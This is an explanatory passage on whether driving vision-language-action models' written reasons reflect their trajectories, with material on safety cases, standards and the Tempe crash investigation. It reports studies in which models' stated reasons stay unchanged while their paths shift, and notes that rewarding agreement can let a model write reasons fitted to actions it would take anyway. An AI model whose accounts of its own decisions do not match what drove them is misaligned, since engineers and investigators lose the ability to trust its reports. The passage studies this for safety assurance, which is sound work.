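One way to test whether a model's written reasons match its driving is to change the scene and check whether the reason and the trajectory change together. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1, a VLA with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded clips. They ran each clip once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances, for 15,968 comparisons: four levels of noise, two of fog, and darker and brighter images. A reason counted as changed if even one word differed.

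The trajectory moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures combine the shifts along the whole path and correspond to typical shifts of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point. In one clip, the model's reason without noise was to keep a distance from the lead vehicle. Under severe noise, it wrote that no other road user needed attention, and its plan did not include the necessary slowing.

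The table shows how often the reason changed and how often the trajectory moved by more than 5 metres, the researchers' threshold for an unsafe shift. The last column is derived from their detection rates.

| Disturbance | Reason changed | Large shift in trajectory | Large shifts with the reason unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 23.5% |
| Mildest noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
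| Brighter images | 31.9% | 34.7% | 27.2% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 40.0% |
| Darker images | 39.0% | 51.7% | 36.5% |
| Severest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 36.7% |

"Unsafe" is too strong a word for these shifts. A combined deviation of 5 metres can mean about 0.6 metres at every point, which is much less than the width of a lane. Even under the most severe noise, the plans' mean distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

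Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between reasons and trajectories correlational, not causal. A strong disturbance can alter each output independently, which would produce the same correlation. The random seed may also widen the gap. The researchers reset it before every run, but if the text and the trajectory draw on the same stream of random numbers, changing the length of the reason changes which numbers the trajectory decoder receives. Running the clean clips with several seeds would show how far the trajectory moves without any disturbance.

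The researchers also stopped the model from writing out its reasons by limiting it to a single token of text. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, with the largest increase in lane changes. Writing text therefore seems to help this model, but the experiment doesn't show that the meaning of the text matters, because producing up to 512 tokens also gives the model more computation. The researchers suggest using meaningless filler of the same length as a control.

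### When the reason stays the same

In about 15 per cent of all comparisons, the trajectory shifted by more than 5 metres while the reason stayed the same word for word. Under the most severe noise, this happened in about a quarter of the clips.

A shift in a car's path that the model's written reasons don't reflect is a safety finding, even if no single shift would have caused a crash. Suppose a model writes "keep lane since the lane ahead is clear" for both clean and noisy images, but its path drifts towards the next lane on the noisy ones. An engineer who searches the fleet's logs for unusual reasons will not find this case. The written reasons omit the effect of the noise, so they can't serve as a complete record of what influenced the car.

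The model described the road with the same confidence on clean and corrupted images, so its wording did not show that anything was wrong either. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, but did not test, that the language part falls back on common phrases when the images are poor, while the trajectory part has no such fallback.

A written reason can stay the same when the trajectory changes and still be correct. For example, "slow down for the lead vehicle" still fits a path that brakes slightly earlier. The engineer should therefore first sort the trajectories into named decisions, such as "stop" or "change lane". If the decision changes from keeping the lane to leaving it but the text still gives a reason for keeping it, the text is wrong about the plan.

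A changed reason can still be a useful signal. In this experiment, 83 per cent of changed reasons came with a large shift in the trajectory. An engineer could therefore rerun logged clips with mild noise and start by reviewing those where the reason changes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies the harder problem of running such checks during driving. Reviewing clips this way works even if the text has no influence on the driving. But an investigator who writes that the car braked because of the lead vehicle needs evidence that the lead vehicle affected the trajectory, which the correlation doesn't provide.

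### Rewriting the reason

Editing a model's written reason while keeping the images fixed directly tests whether the reason affects the driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with AutoVLA, two Alpamayo models and Orion in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, edited the text and computed a new trajectory. Some edits reversed the written decision, for example by changing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a statement that the path was clear. Others inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with filler or deleted it.

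A network may react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. If D is the distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

Δ = D(a_edit, a_original) − D(a_paraphrase, a_original).

Suppose reversing the decision in a written reason moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing the reason moves it by 0.7 (invented numbers). Then only 0.2 metres can be due to the change in meaning. To judge how large such differences are, Manalu and colleagues compared them with the shift from blanking out the cameras. Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of a reason had a small effect by this standard.

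They also removed the object cited in each model's written reason, using an image editor that erases shadows and reflections as well. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory. They discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights, which left 104 to 164 objects for each of three models. Overall, they conclude that the models' reasons are only weakly coupled to their driving.

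If editing the written reason changes the trajectory only slightly, the trajectory decoder may be ignoring the text, or it may be using the text but giving more weight to the images. The second would often be desirable. If a pedestrian is in plain view and somebody inserts "the path ahead is clear", a safe planner should still stop.

Hiding the images separates these explanations. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CausalDriveBench* on a single scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 and another VLA, OpenREAD, five false reasons, including a red signal, an approaching pedestrian and a left turn. With the images available, neither model's trajectory changed noticeably. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories varied with the reason, and they varied more when the car's past motion was also hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories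 remained similar in all conditions.

OpenREAD therefore seems to read the text but give priority to the cameras, while Alpamayo-1.5 seems to ignore the text. One scene is not enough to show this for either model in general. In the single-token experiment on Alpamayo R1, text helped on average across nearly 2,000 clips, but it could easily give no benefit on a clear road with a green light.

### Asking about a scene that did not happen

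In their main test, Chembu and colleagues ask a model what would happen in an altered scene and compare the answer with its driving. They labelled the road users and objects in 850 recorded scenes by their effect on the car. A green light, for example, is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but could step out, and a car parked off to the side is irrelevant. A language model proposed the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46 per cent of the scenes.

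The researchers used the labels to create 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also constructed reference trajectories for 1,000 of the altered scenes. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Results for six of the driving models follow.

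| Model | Questions answered correctly | Trajectory unchanged in altered scene | Trajectory changed appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA | 69% | 23% | 15% |
| Orion | 57% | 99% | 0% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| RecogDrive | 54% | 89% | 4% |
| WiseAD | 39% | 17% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 37% | 34% | 17% |

ImpromptuVLA gave the best answers of the ten driving models but rarely changed its trajectory to match them. WiseAD answered most questions incorrectly, yet adapted its trajectory far more often than any other model. A model's correct statement that the car would stop at a red light is therefore poor evidence that the model would plan to stop.

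Chembu and colleagues also report that accuracy on the questions and trajectory error in the original scenes are uncorrelated across the 13 models (r = −0.1). This is weaker evidence than the table because, with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

The test is also flawed as a measure of driving because the red light exists only in the question, while the cameras still show a green one. A model that keeps driving may be relying on its cameras instead of the text, as it probably should on a road. The unchanged trajectories show that a written premise doesn't change the plan, but they don't show that the car would run a real red light. To test that, an engineer has to edit the images or change the light in a simulator.

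### Training reasons and actions to agree

Training can strengthen the link between a model's written reasons and its driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better trajectories even where its reasons had not improved or had become worse, so rewarding good driving was evidently not enough to produce good reasons.

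They then trained a separate critic network, called Pinocchio, to check five links in the model's output. Pinocchio checks whether the scene description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, and the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification. It also checks whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre and fits the justification. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks.

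This raised the faithfulness score by 4 per cent over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and by 18 per cent over training on trajectory error alone, while driving performance stayed competitive. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare situations created by editing images. For instance, the car should change lanes when a fallen tree blocks its lane, and continue straight when the tree is absent. This is the best evidence here that training for consistent reasons can improve behaviour, because it measures how the model responds to the scene as well as whether its reasons match its actions.

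Agreement between a model's written reason and its trajectory doesn't prove that the trajectory follows from the reason. A model can earn a reward for agreement by making its trajectory follow its reason, or by writing a reason that fits a trajectory it would have planned anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A perfect consistency check would pass every model whose reasons determine its actions, but it could also pass a model that bypasses its reasons.

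Rewarding agreement may also weaken a model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5's training included such a reward, and its accuracy on Chembu and colleagues' questions was 33.7 percentage points lower than that of the general model it was built from. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from driving, lost only 2.3 points. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the agreement reward ties reasons to typical driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual scenes. They compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models, so this remains a hypothesis. A company that adds an agreement reward should repeat the reason-editing test afterwards, with and without the images, because a higher agreement score can't show whether the reasons have adapted to the driving or the driving to the reasons.

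## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

A finding about a model, such as that a red gleam on a building can make the car stop, becomes safety evidence only when an engineer works out which claim about the car it supports or undermines. The engineer also has to work out how often the situation occurs on the road.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles in its lane". Evidence is a record that other people can check, such as the results of 1,000 simulated runs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. For example, a developer might divide the claim into day, night and rain, cite test results for each, and state the assumption that no other condition matters.

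A safety argument divided by driving conditions assumes that the list of conditions is complete. That assumption is hard to support with tests, because engineers test the conditions they have thought of. An explanation can show that it is false. For example, if lowering the sun in a scene flips the system's decision and sun height isn't on the list, the argument needs another branch. A search that finds no flip is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the generator used to edit the scenes may be unable to produce the condition that matters.

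AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides reusable argument patterns for machine-learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The top claim is that, in a defined environment, the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. The supporting argument has two branches, one for development and one for deployment. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned component that brakes for pedestrians.

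The pattern assumes that the allocated requirements are correct and leaves the safety case for the whole car to justify them. Those requirements affect the significance of findings such as the robotaxi planner receiving no information about cyclists. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements for a learned component if a conventional one provides redundancy. If the safety case relies on the rule-based backup to stop for cyclists, the planner could meet its requirements without that information, but the engineer would need evidence that the backup works wherever a cyclist can appear.

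### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour that occurs without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, not a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case for the whole product should cover and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

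Priyadershi and colleagues, whose paper reports the 1,996-clip experiment, also trace demands for explanatory evidence to particular clauses. The table combines some of these with the AMLAS stages.

| Source | What it asks for | What an explanation could supply |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, clause 7 | A list of triggering conditions | Candidates from scene edits and simulation searches |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 6.7 and 13.3 | An analysis of how errors in the AI arise and spread | A test of each step from condition to hazard |
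| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | Identification of gaps in the dataset | Conditions that flip decisions but are rare in the data |
| AMLAS, stages 2 and 5 | Requirements for the model and tests against them | A measurable condition to include in both |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | Monitoring in use and updates to the safety case | Known weaknesses to look for in fleet data |

Priyadershi and colleagues use ISO 26262 mainly for its life-cycle structure, and leave out UL 4600.

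ISO 21448 also mentions interpretability directly. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing whether a model's decisions depend on relevant data or on artefacts. The paper adds that a company can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion, but choosing the threshold would be difficult. In the experiment with a brightness patch in the corner of the image, a limit on the patch's share of the attribution would have separated the faulty steering model from the sound one, but an engineer can set such a limit only if they already know where the shortcut is, as the researchers did.

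### The UN regulation in late 2026

Safety cases will soon be legally required for automated driving in many countries. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and monitor their cars after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

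The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating the rules into national law but can decline if they give a reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

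The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, probably at the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that an official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Approval authorities will therefore have to judge arguments as well as test results. An explanation could contribute to both the audited management system, which covers how the company works, and the safety case, which covers a particular driving system. For example, the management system might require engineers to rerun every unexplained stop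 with nearby objects deleted, and the safety case would contain the results.

In March 2027, the forum is due to adopt a guidance document on what counts as evidence. Much remains unresolved, according to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems that raises concerns about limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the root cause of accidents. It proposes identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules. The group responsible for such amendments first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. A British paper points out that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

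The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a company's processes, partly so that authorities don't have to approve every updated model again. This would make the company's own regression tests more important, because retraining can make earlier explanations obsolete.

American carmakers object to the process requirements for a different reason. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against measurable federal standards. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supports adopting the global rules but argues that requirements for safety cases go beyond the usual scope of federal standards. It also argues that regulating processes sets no minimum level of safety and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The objection about judgement applies strongly to explanations, because two engineers can read the same heat map differently, but much less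 to a test that anyone can repeat.

### Following one finding

In an invented example, a car's log shows that it stopped successfully for a white lorry standing across the lane. Editing the scene to lower the sun behind the lorry changes the planner's decision from "stop" to "go". At this point the engineer may suspect a problem, but the only evidence is one altered camera image.

She first checks that reconstructing the image without the edit doesn't change the decision. Then she builds the scene in a simulator and varies the sun's position, the lorry's colour and the car's speed. The car usually fails to stop for a pale vehicle when the sun is behind that vehicle, less than 10 degrees above the horizon, and within 15 degrees of the direction of travel. It stops for dark lorries under the same sun. A second simulator gives similar results, as does a track test at sunset with a white foam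 target. This combination now counts as a triggering condition under ISO 21448 because it can occur on a real road.

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in the AI, which causes an error that can spread through the system. For the lorry, the chain might be:

1. The sun is low behind a pale trailer.
2. The detector can't distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.
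3. The detector's output contains no lorry.
4. The planner keeps its speed.

Each step is a hypothesis that the engineer can test separately. She can insert the missing lorry into the detector's output. If the planner then brakes, it responds correctly to correct input. She can also darken the trailer in the images without changing the sun. If the detector then finds the lorry, low contrast is a good explanation for the miss. With an end-to-end model, she can change the images and observe the trajectory, but the steps in between are much harder to test because the model has no separate list of detected objects.

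Hawkins and colleagues give an example of how to turn a requirement for the whole car into one for a model. The car must correctly locate pedestrians near a crossing when it is 50 metres from the crossing. For the network, this means that the boxes it draws around people may be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would fit.

The lorry needs similar treatment. At 80 km/h, with half a second before hard braking of 7 metres per second every second, the car needs

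22.2 × 0.5 + 22.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 46 metres

to stop. The engineer might therefore require the detector to find a stationary vehicle at 60 metres, whatever its colour, with the sun at any height above the horizon. A requirement that mentioned only white lorries would be too narrow, since a pale van or a silver tanker could disappear in the same way. For an end-to-end model, the requirement would have to apply to the trajectory, for example that the planned path ends at least two metres before the lorry.

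In AMLAS, a team whose model fails verification can return to model learning, the data or the requirements. If the training set contains few pale vehicles against a low sun, the team collects or simulates more. It should also add scenes with a low sun and a clear road. Otherwise the network may learn to treat a low sun as a reason to brake, and the car would stop needlessly.

**Testing the new release.** The team keeps some of the low-sun scenes out of training and uses them as a regression test for this and every later release. It also reruns the rest of the test suite, because new data can make a planner worse elsewhere. The team should also recheck the explanation, because if the retrained detector still fails in some low-sun scenes, the cause may no longer be the trailer's contrast.

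Until the new release is ready, the company can restrict the operational design domain or add a run-time monitor. Because the detector overlooks the white lorry, the monitor can respond to low sun instead. It can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time and the car's location and heading, and reduce speed whenever the sun is low ahead. This slows the car on many clear roads, but it doesn't depend on the faulty detector.

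The regression results, the track test and the monitor's specification go into the safety case. The edited image that started the work can stay in the development records, because no claim depends on it.

### How much of the risk the finding covers

Whether this repair makes the car much safer depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the engineer ran 1,000 simulated encounters with stationary vehicles before the repair, and a failure rule marked the region where the sun is low and the vehicle is pale. Forty of the 50 runs inside that region failed, as did two of the 950 outside it. In the fleet's logs, only one in a thousand real encounters with a stationary vehicle falls inside the region.

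To estimate the failure rate on the road, she weights each region's rate by its share w of real encounters:

P(failure) = w_in · (40/50) + w_out · (2/950).

| | Failed runs | Failure rate | Share of real encounters | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Outside the region | 2 of 950 | 0.21% | 99.9% | 0.21% |

The estimated total failure rate is 0.29 per cent, or about one failure in 344 encounters. The region contains 95 per cent of the failed runs but only 28 per cent of the expected failures on the road. Fixing every failure in the region would therefore leave nearly three quarters of the expected failures, and the rule doesn't explain any of those.

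The result depends heavily on the exposure figure. If the region made up 1 per cent of real encounters instead of 0.1, the total failure rate would be about 1 per cent, and nearly four fifths of the failures would lie inside the region. The two regions contribute equally when the share is about 0.26 per cent. An engineer who can't tell whether the true share is above or below that figure doesn't know which region contributes more failures. Counting sunsets and pale lorries in the fleet's logs may answer this better than running more simulations.

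The estimate for the outside region is also uncertain because it comes from two failures, which give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.76 per cent. It applies to the road only if the 950 runs resemble real encounters. The rate on the road may be much lower if the runs came from an evolutionary search, which favours difficult scenes, or higher if the simulator leaves out rain. Two failures are too few for a rule learner, but the engineer can investigate each one, for example by deleting one object at a time and rerunning the planner.

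Now suppose the team retrains the network and runs 1,000 new encounters in the same proportions, and none fail. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. According to the rule of three, the name for the 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper limits are

- 3/50 = 6 per cent inside the region
- 3/950 = 0.32 per cent outside it.

After weighting, the inside region can add at most about 0.006 percentage points to the total, so it no longer matters much. But the limit for the outside region is higher than the 0.21 per cent estimated before the repair, so 950 clean runs are not enough to show that the car has improved there. To bring that limit down to 0.01 per cent, the team would need 30,000 clean runs, which at 30 seconds each would take more than ten days on one computer.

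The rule of three also assumes independent runs drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. A regression suite doesn't satisfy this assumption, because engineers choose its scenes and adjust the software until it passes. A thousand passes in a suite that the team has used for a year show that old faults haven't returned, but they don't give an upper bound on the failure rate in new scenes.

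Finally, these figures count all failures equally. Hitting a lorry at 80 km/h is far worse than stopping half a metre too late behind a parked car. The low-sun region could therefore deserve priority even though it contains fewer of the expected failures, so the safety case should report severity alongside frequency.

### A rubric for matching methods to evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues try to decide in advance what evidence each explanation method can supply. They derive 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, covering seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, run-time monitoring and incident investigation. They then score six classes of method by the type of output each produces, regardless of how well the method is carried out.

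For example, the first criterion for hazard identification is that the output contains a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model satisfies it because its graph has arrows. A counterfactual scene edit partly satisfies it because it shows one path at a time. SHAP fails it because it returns a ranked list. A method gets two points for satisfying a criterion, one for partly satisfying it, and none for failing it. The last column of the table shows the total.

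| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing (following an effect back to its source) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| A VLA's written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

In the paper, the gap for each stage is the best score of any causal method minus the best score of any non-causal one, divided by the maximum possible score. A stage is called "causal-necessary" if its gap is at least 30 per cent. In hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of 62.5 per cent. The gap is 50 per cent for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods have no advantage in the other four stages. SHAP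 is acceptable for safety requirements and verification, and written reasons tie with causal models for run-time monitoring.

The rubric is a useful warning against choosing a method because it is popular. Even an accurate ranking of features doesn't describe how low sun leads to a collision. But the conclusion that three stages require causal methods is less well supported than the scores suggest.

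Priyadershi and colleagues both wrote the criteria and did the scoring. They acknowledge this, plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. They also show that all three verdicts hold if any one score drops by one step. But two changes can be enough to overturn a verdict. In data management, the best non-causal score is 3 out of 6, with every criterion partly satisfied. If an outside rater raised two of those three criteria to full marks, the gap would fall from 50 to 17 per cent. Two similar upgrades in incident investigation would reduce its gap to 25 per cent. Overturning the hazard identification verdict would take three upgrades.

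The wording of the criteria also favours causal models. Where standards call for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal" in Pearl's sense, which involves interventions and counterfactuals. They point out that engineers may mean only a well-reasoned account, and that other interpretations would favour causal methods less. A criterion that requires arrows rules out methods that produce a list instead of a graph. The criterion for controlling confounders comes from a table in ISO/PAS 8800 that lists Bayesian networks among possible techniques, so it requires every method to have an advantage of one optional technique. Without this criterion, the causal model would still lead on hazard identification by at least half the available points.

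More seriously, the rubric treats some interventions as correlational. If an engineer deletes a van from the planner's input and reruns the planner, only the deletion or randomness in the software can have changed the output. The result is therefore causal evidence about the planner, though not about events on the street. The rubric also places SHAP at association, the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. That is fair for conditional Shapley values, but interventional Shapley values come from running the model on inputs that the analyst has set.

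Priyadershi and colleagues compared clean clips with clips they had altered, which by Pearl's definition measures the effect of an intervention, although they call it a correlational screen. The comparison detected more of the changes than the learned causal graph did, even though causal models have the highest score in the rubric. The rubric scores only the type of output, so the graph would keep its full marks for hazard identification even if every arrow were wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this and describe a suitable output type as necessary but not sufficient.

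Scoring each method separately also hides what the methods can do together. The engineer in the lorry example established a directed chain without fitting a causal model. She did it by editing images, searching in simulation and inserting the missing lorry into the detector's output. Her evidence would meet the demand in ISO/PAS 8800 at least as well as a graph learned from logs. The standards give good reason to ask for causal evidence about hazards and incidents, but an engineer who can rerun the system can often get it from controlled experiments. Causal models are more useful where she can't run those experiments, such as for the behaviour of other road users or for logs from a car whose software is no longer available.

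### Assurance evidence or development aid

Experts disagree about whether explanations belong in a safety case. Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew about both AI certification and explanation methods. All of them considered transparency important for safe AI, which is unsurprising given their work, but they split into two groups over its role in certification.

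One group of interviewees expected explanations to have little influence. Some of them thought that other measures, such as minimum performance figures, would be enough. Others doubted that explanations of complex systems could ever be robust or complete enough, and noted that these explanations can become too intricate to be useful. Almost all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies, which makes it hard to set a required level.

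The other group included many who had used explanation methods successfully. They argued that explanations should count as evidence because certification exists to prevent harmful defects, and explanations have revealed defects early in development. But they saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still making the judgement.

Two interviewees raised a problem specific to using explanations as evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's documents meet the standard and assume the documents are correct, which is usually reasonable for a brake test. But a heat map can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest, like the maps that highlighted disconnected parts of an image. A dishonest company can also produce almost any explanation it likes. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct,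 which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier needs the expertise to check how the manufacturer produced them.

The interviews don't show how common either view is, because Fresz and colleagues recruited the participants from their own networks, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The study also predates ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN regulation. Some of the doubts still apply, however. Several interviewees used SHAP because it was free and easy to apply, although they didn't trust its results, and the rubric from two years later still lists popularity as a reason engineers choose the wrong method.

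As sceptics argue, an explanation is weak direct evidence for a safety claim. For example, a heat map that highlights a pedestrian is weak support for the claim that the car stops for pedestrians, and a few hundred varied tests would be much stronger. But explanations are useful beyond development because they can justify the choice of tests, which tests can't do by themselves.

Another interviewee pointed out that conventional safety engineering often assumes a test on one input also covers similar inputs, so a program that handles 49 km/h correctly can be trusted at 48. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which inputs count as similar, and two lorries that look alike to a person may lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

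An engineer can use an explanation to group test cases. If the detector loses the lorry because of low contrast with the sky, then a white van at sunset belongs in the same group as the lorry, but a dark lorry at sunset does not. The engineer can check this by testing new vehicles at several levels of contrast. If the failures depend on contrast and not vehicle type, she has a reason to choose tests by contrast, and she can include that reason in the safety argument with the results as evidence. If the explanation later turns out to be wrong, the individual test results are still valid, but they no longer justify claims about untested vehicles.

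## Explaining a crash or near miss from the logs

A crash investigator has to explain one decision the car has already made, whereas a safety case contains claims about how a car will behave in many situations. The scene no longer exists, so the main evidence is whatever the car recorded.

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on an empty road at night and a lorry nearly hits it from behind. The investigator copies the logs and identifies the software version the car was running. She then feeds the recorded sensor data through that version and checks whether it brakes again at the same moment. If it doesn't, the replay is missing something, and experiments on it can't explain the braking.

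Next she steps through the replay to find the moment when the planned trajectory flips from "go" to "stop". After a collision, she also finds the last moment when a different decision would have prevented it. Finally, she changes one input at a time. If the software still brakes when she deletes a plastic bag from the sensor data, but drives on when she deletes a radar echo from a manhole cover, then the echo was necessary for the braking and the bag was not.

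The investigator can rely on the recording only up to the altered software's first decision that differs from the original. After that, the car would soon reach positions from which no camera recorded anything, so the investigator has to rebuild the scene in a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

### What the car must have recorded

| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
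| Sensor data with exact times, from before the start of the model's memory | To give the software the same input |
| Software version, network weights, map and sensor calibration | To run the same system |
| Random seeds and the order of internal messages | To get the same output each time |
| Detections, predicted paths and planned trajectories | To check the replay and find where the error began |
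| Brake and steering commands, and the car's movement | To separate the planner's choice from a backup's |

An ordinary crash recorder stores far less. US rules define an event data recorder as a device that records the vehicle's motion just before or during a crash, such as its speed over time (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, 2025, technical report for NHTSA). Such a record can show that a car didn't brake, but not whether its software had detected a pedestrian.

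The software version matters because an update can remove the behaviour under investigation. In April 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 300 vehicles whose software could mispredict the movement of buses and articulated lorries. The recall notice lists two software versions (NHTSA, 2023). An investigator who replayed an earlier bus crash on the repaired software might see the car brake correctly, which would show that the repair works but would not explain the crash.

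Some planners draw random numbers to generate a trajectory, and an investigator can't reproduce the original run without the original seed. If such a planner brakes in 30 of 100 replays, she knows only that braking was possible. A simulator that gives the surrounding traffic new random behaviour in every run has the same weakness, because it shows what tends to happen from that starting point rather than what happened in the original run.

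### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data and a playback of the sensor and vehicle records from Uber, and used them to build a timeline of what the software had computed.

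The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car didn't brake for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
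| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, was normally to follow that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A single position doesn't show the direction of travel, so after most changes the system treated the woman as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the system predicted a path along the left lane. She was in fact walking across the road towards the car's lane.

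The timeline also lets us estimate the last moment when automatic braking could have stopped the car in time. Uber had limited the braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, so reaching that limit took 1.4 seconds. From 72 km/h, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped. It was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the crash. At that moment, the system classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

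When the car predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, 0.2 seconds before impact. Without the delay, braking within the same limits would have slowed the car by only about 13 km/h by the original moment of impact, so the larger error was in the earlier predictions.

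Uber revised its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to predict that a pedestrian may cross where there is no crossing. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the brakes build force four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking now stays on while Uber's system is driving, whereas before it switched off.

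Uber then tested its September 2018 software on the crash and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result supports the claim that the new version handles this scene. But that version contained all the software changes above and others, so the result can't show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough on its own. To test that, an investigator would have to make only that change to the software that was running during the crash and replay the log.

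The two NTSB documents also describe this test differently. According to the factual report, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, while the final report says it simulated the circumstances of the crash from the pedestrian's known positions. The difference matters because a simulated pedestrian may be easier to recognise than the one the sensors recorded.

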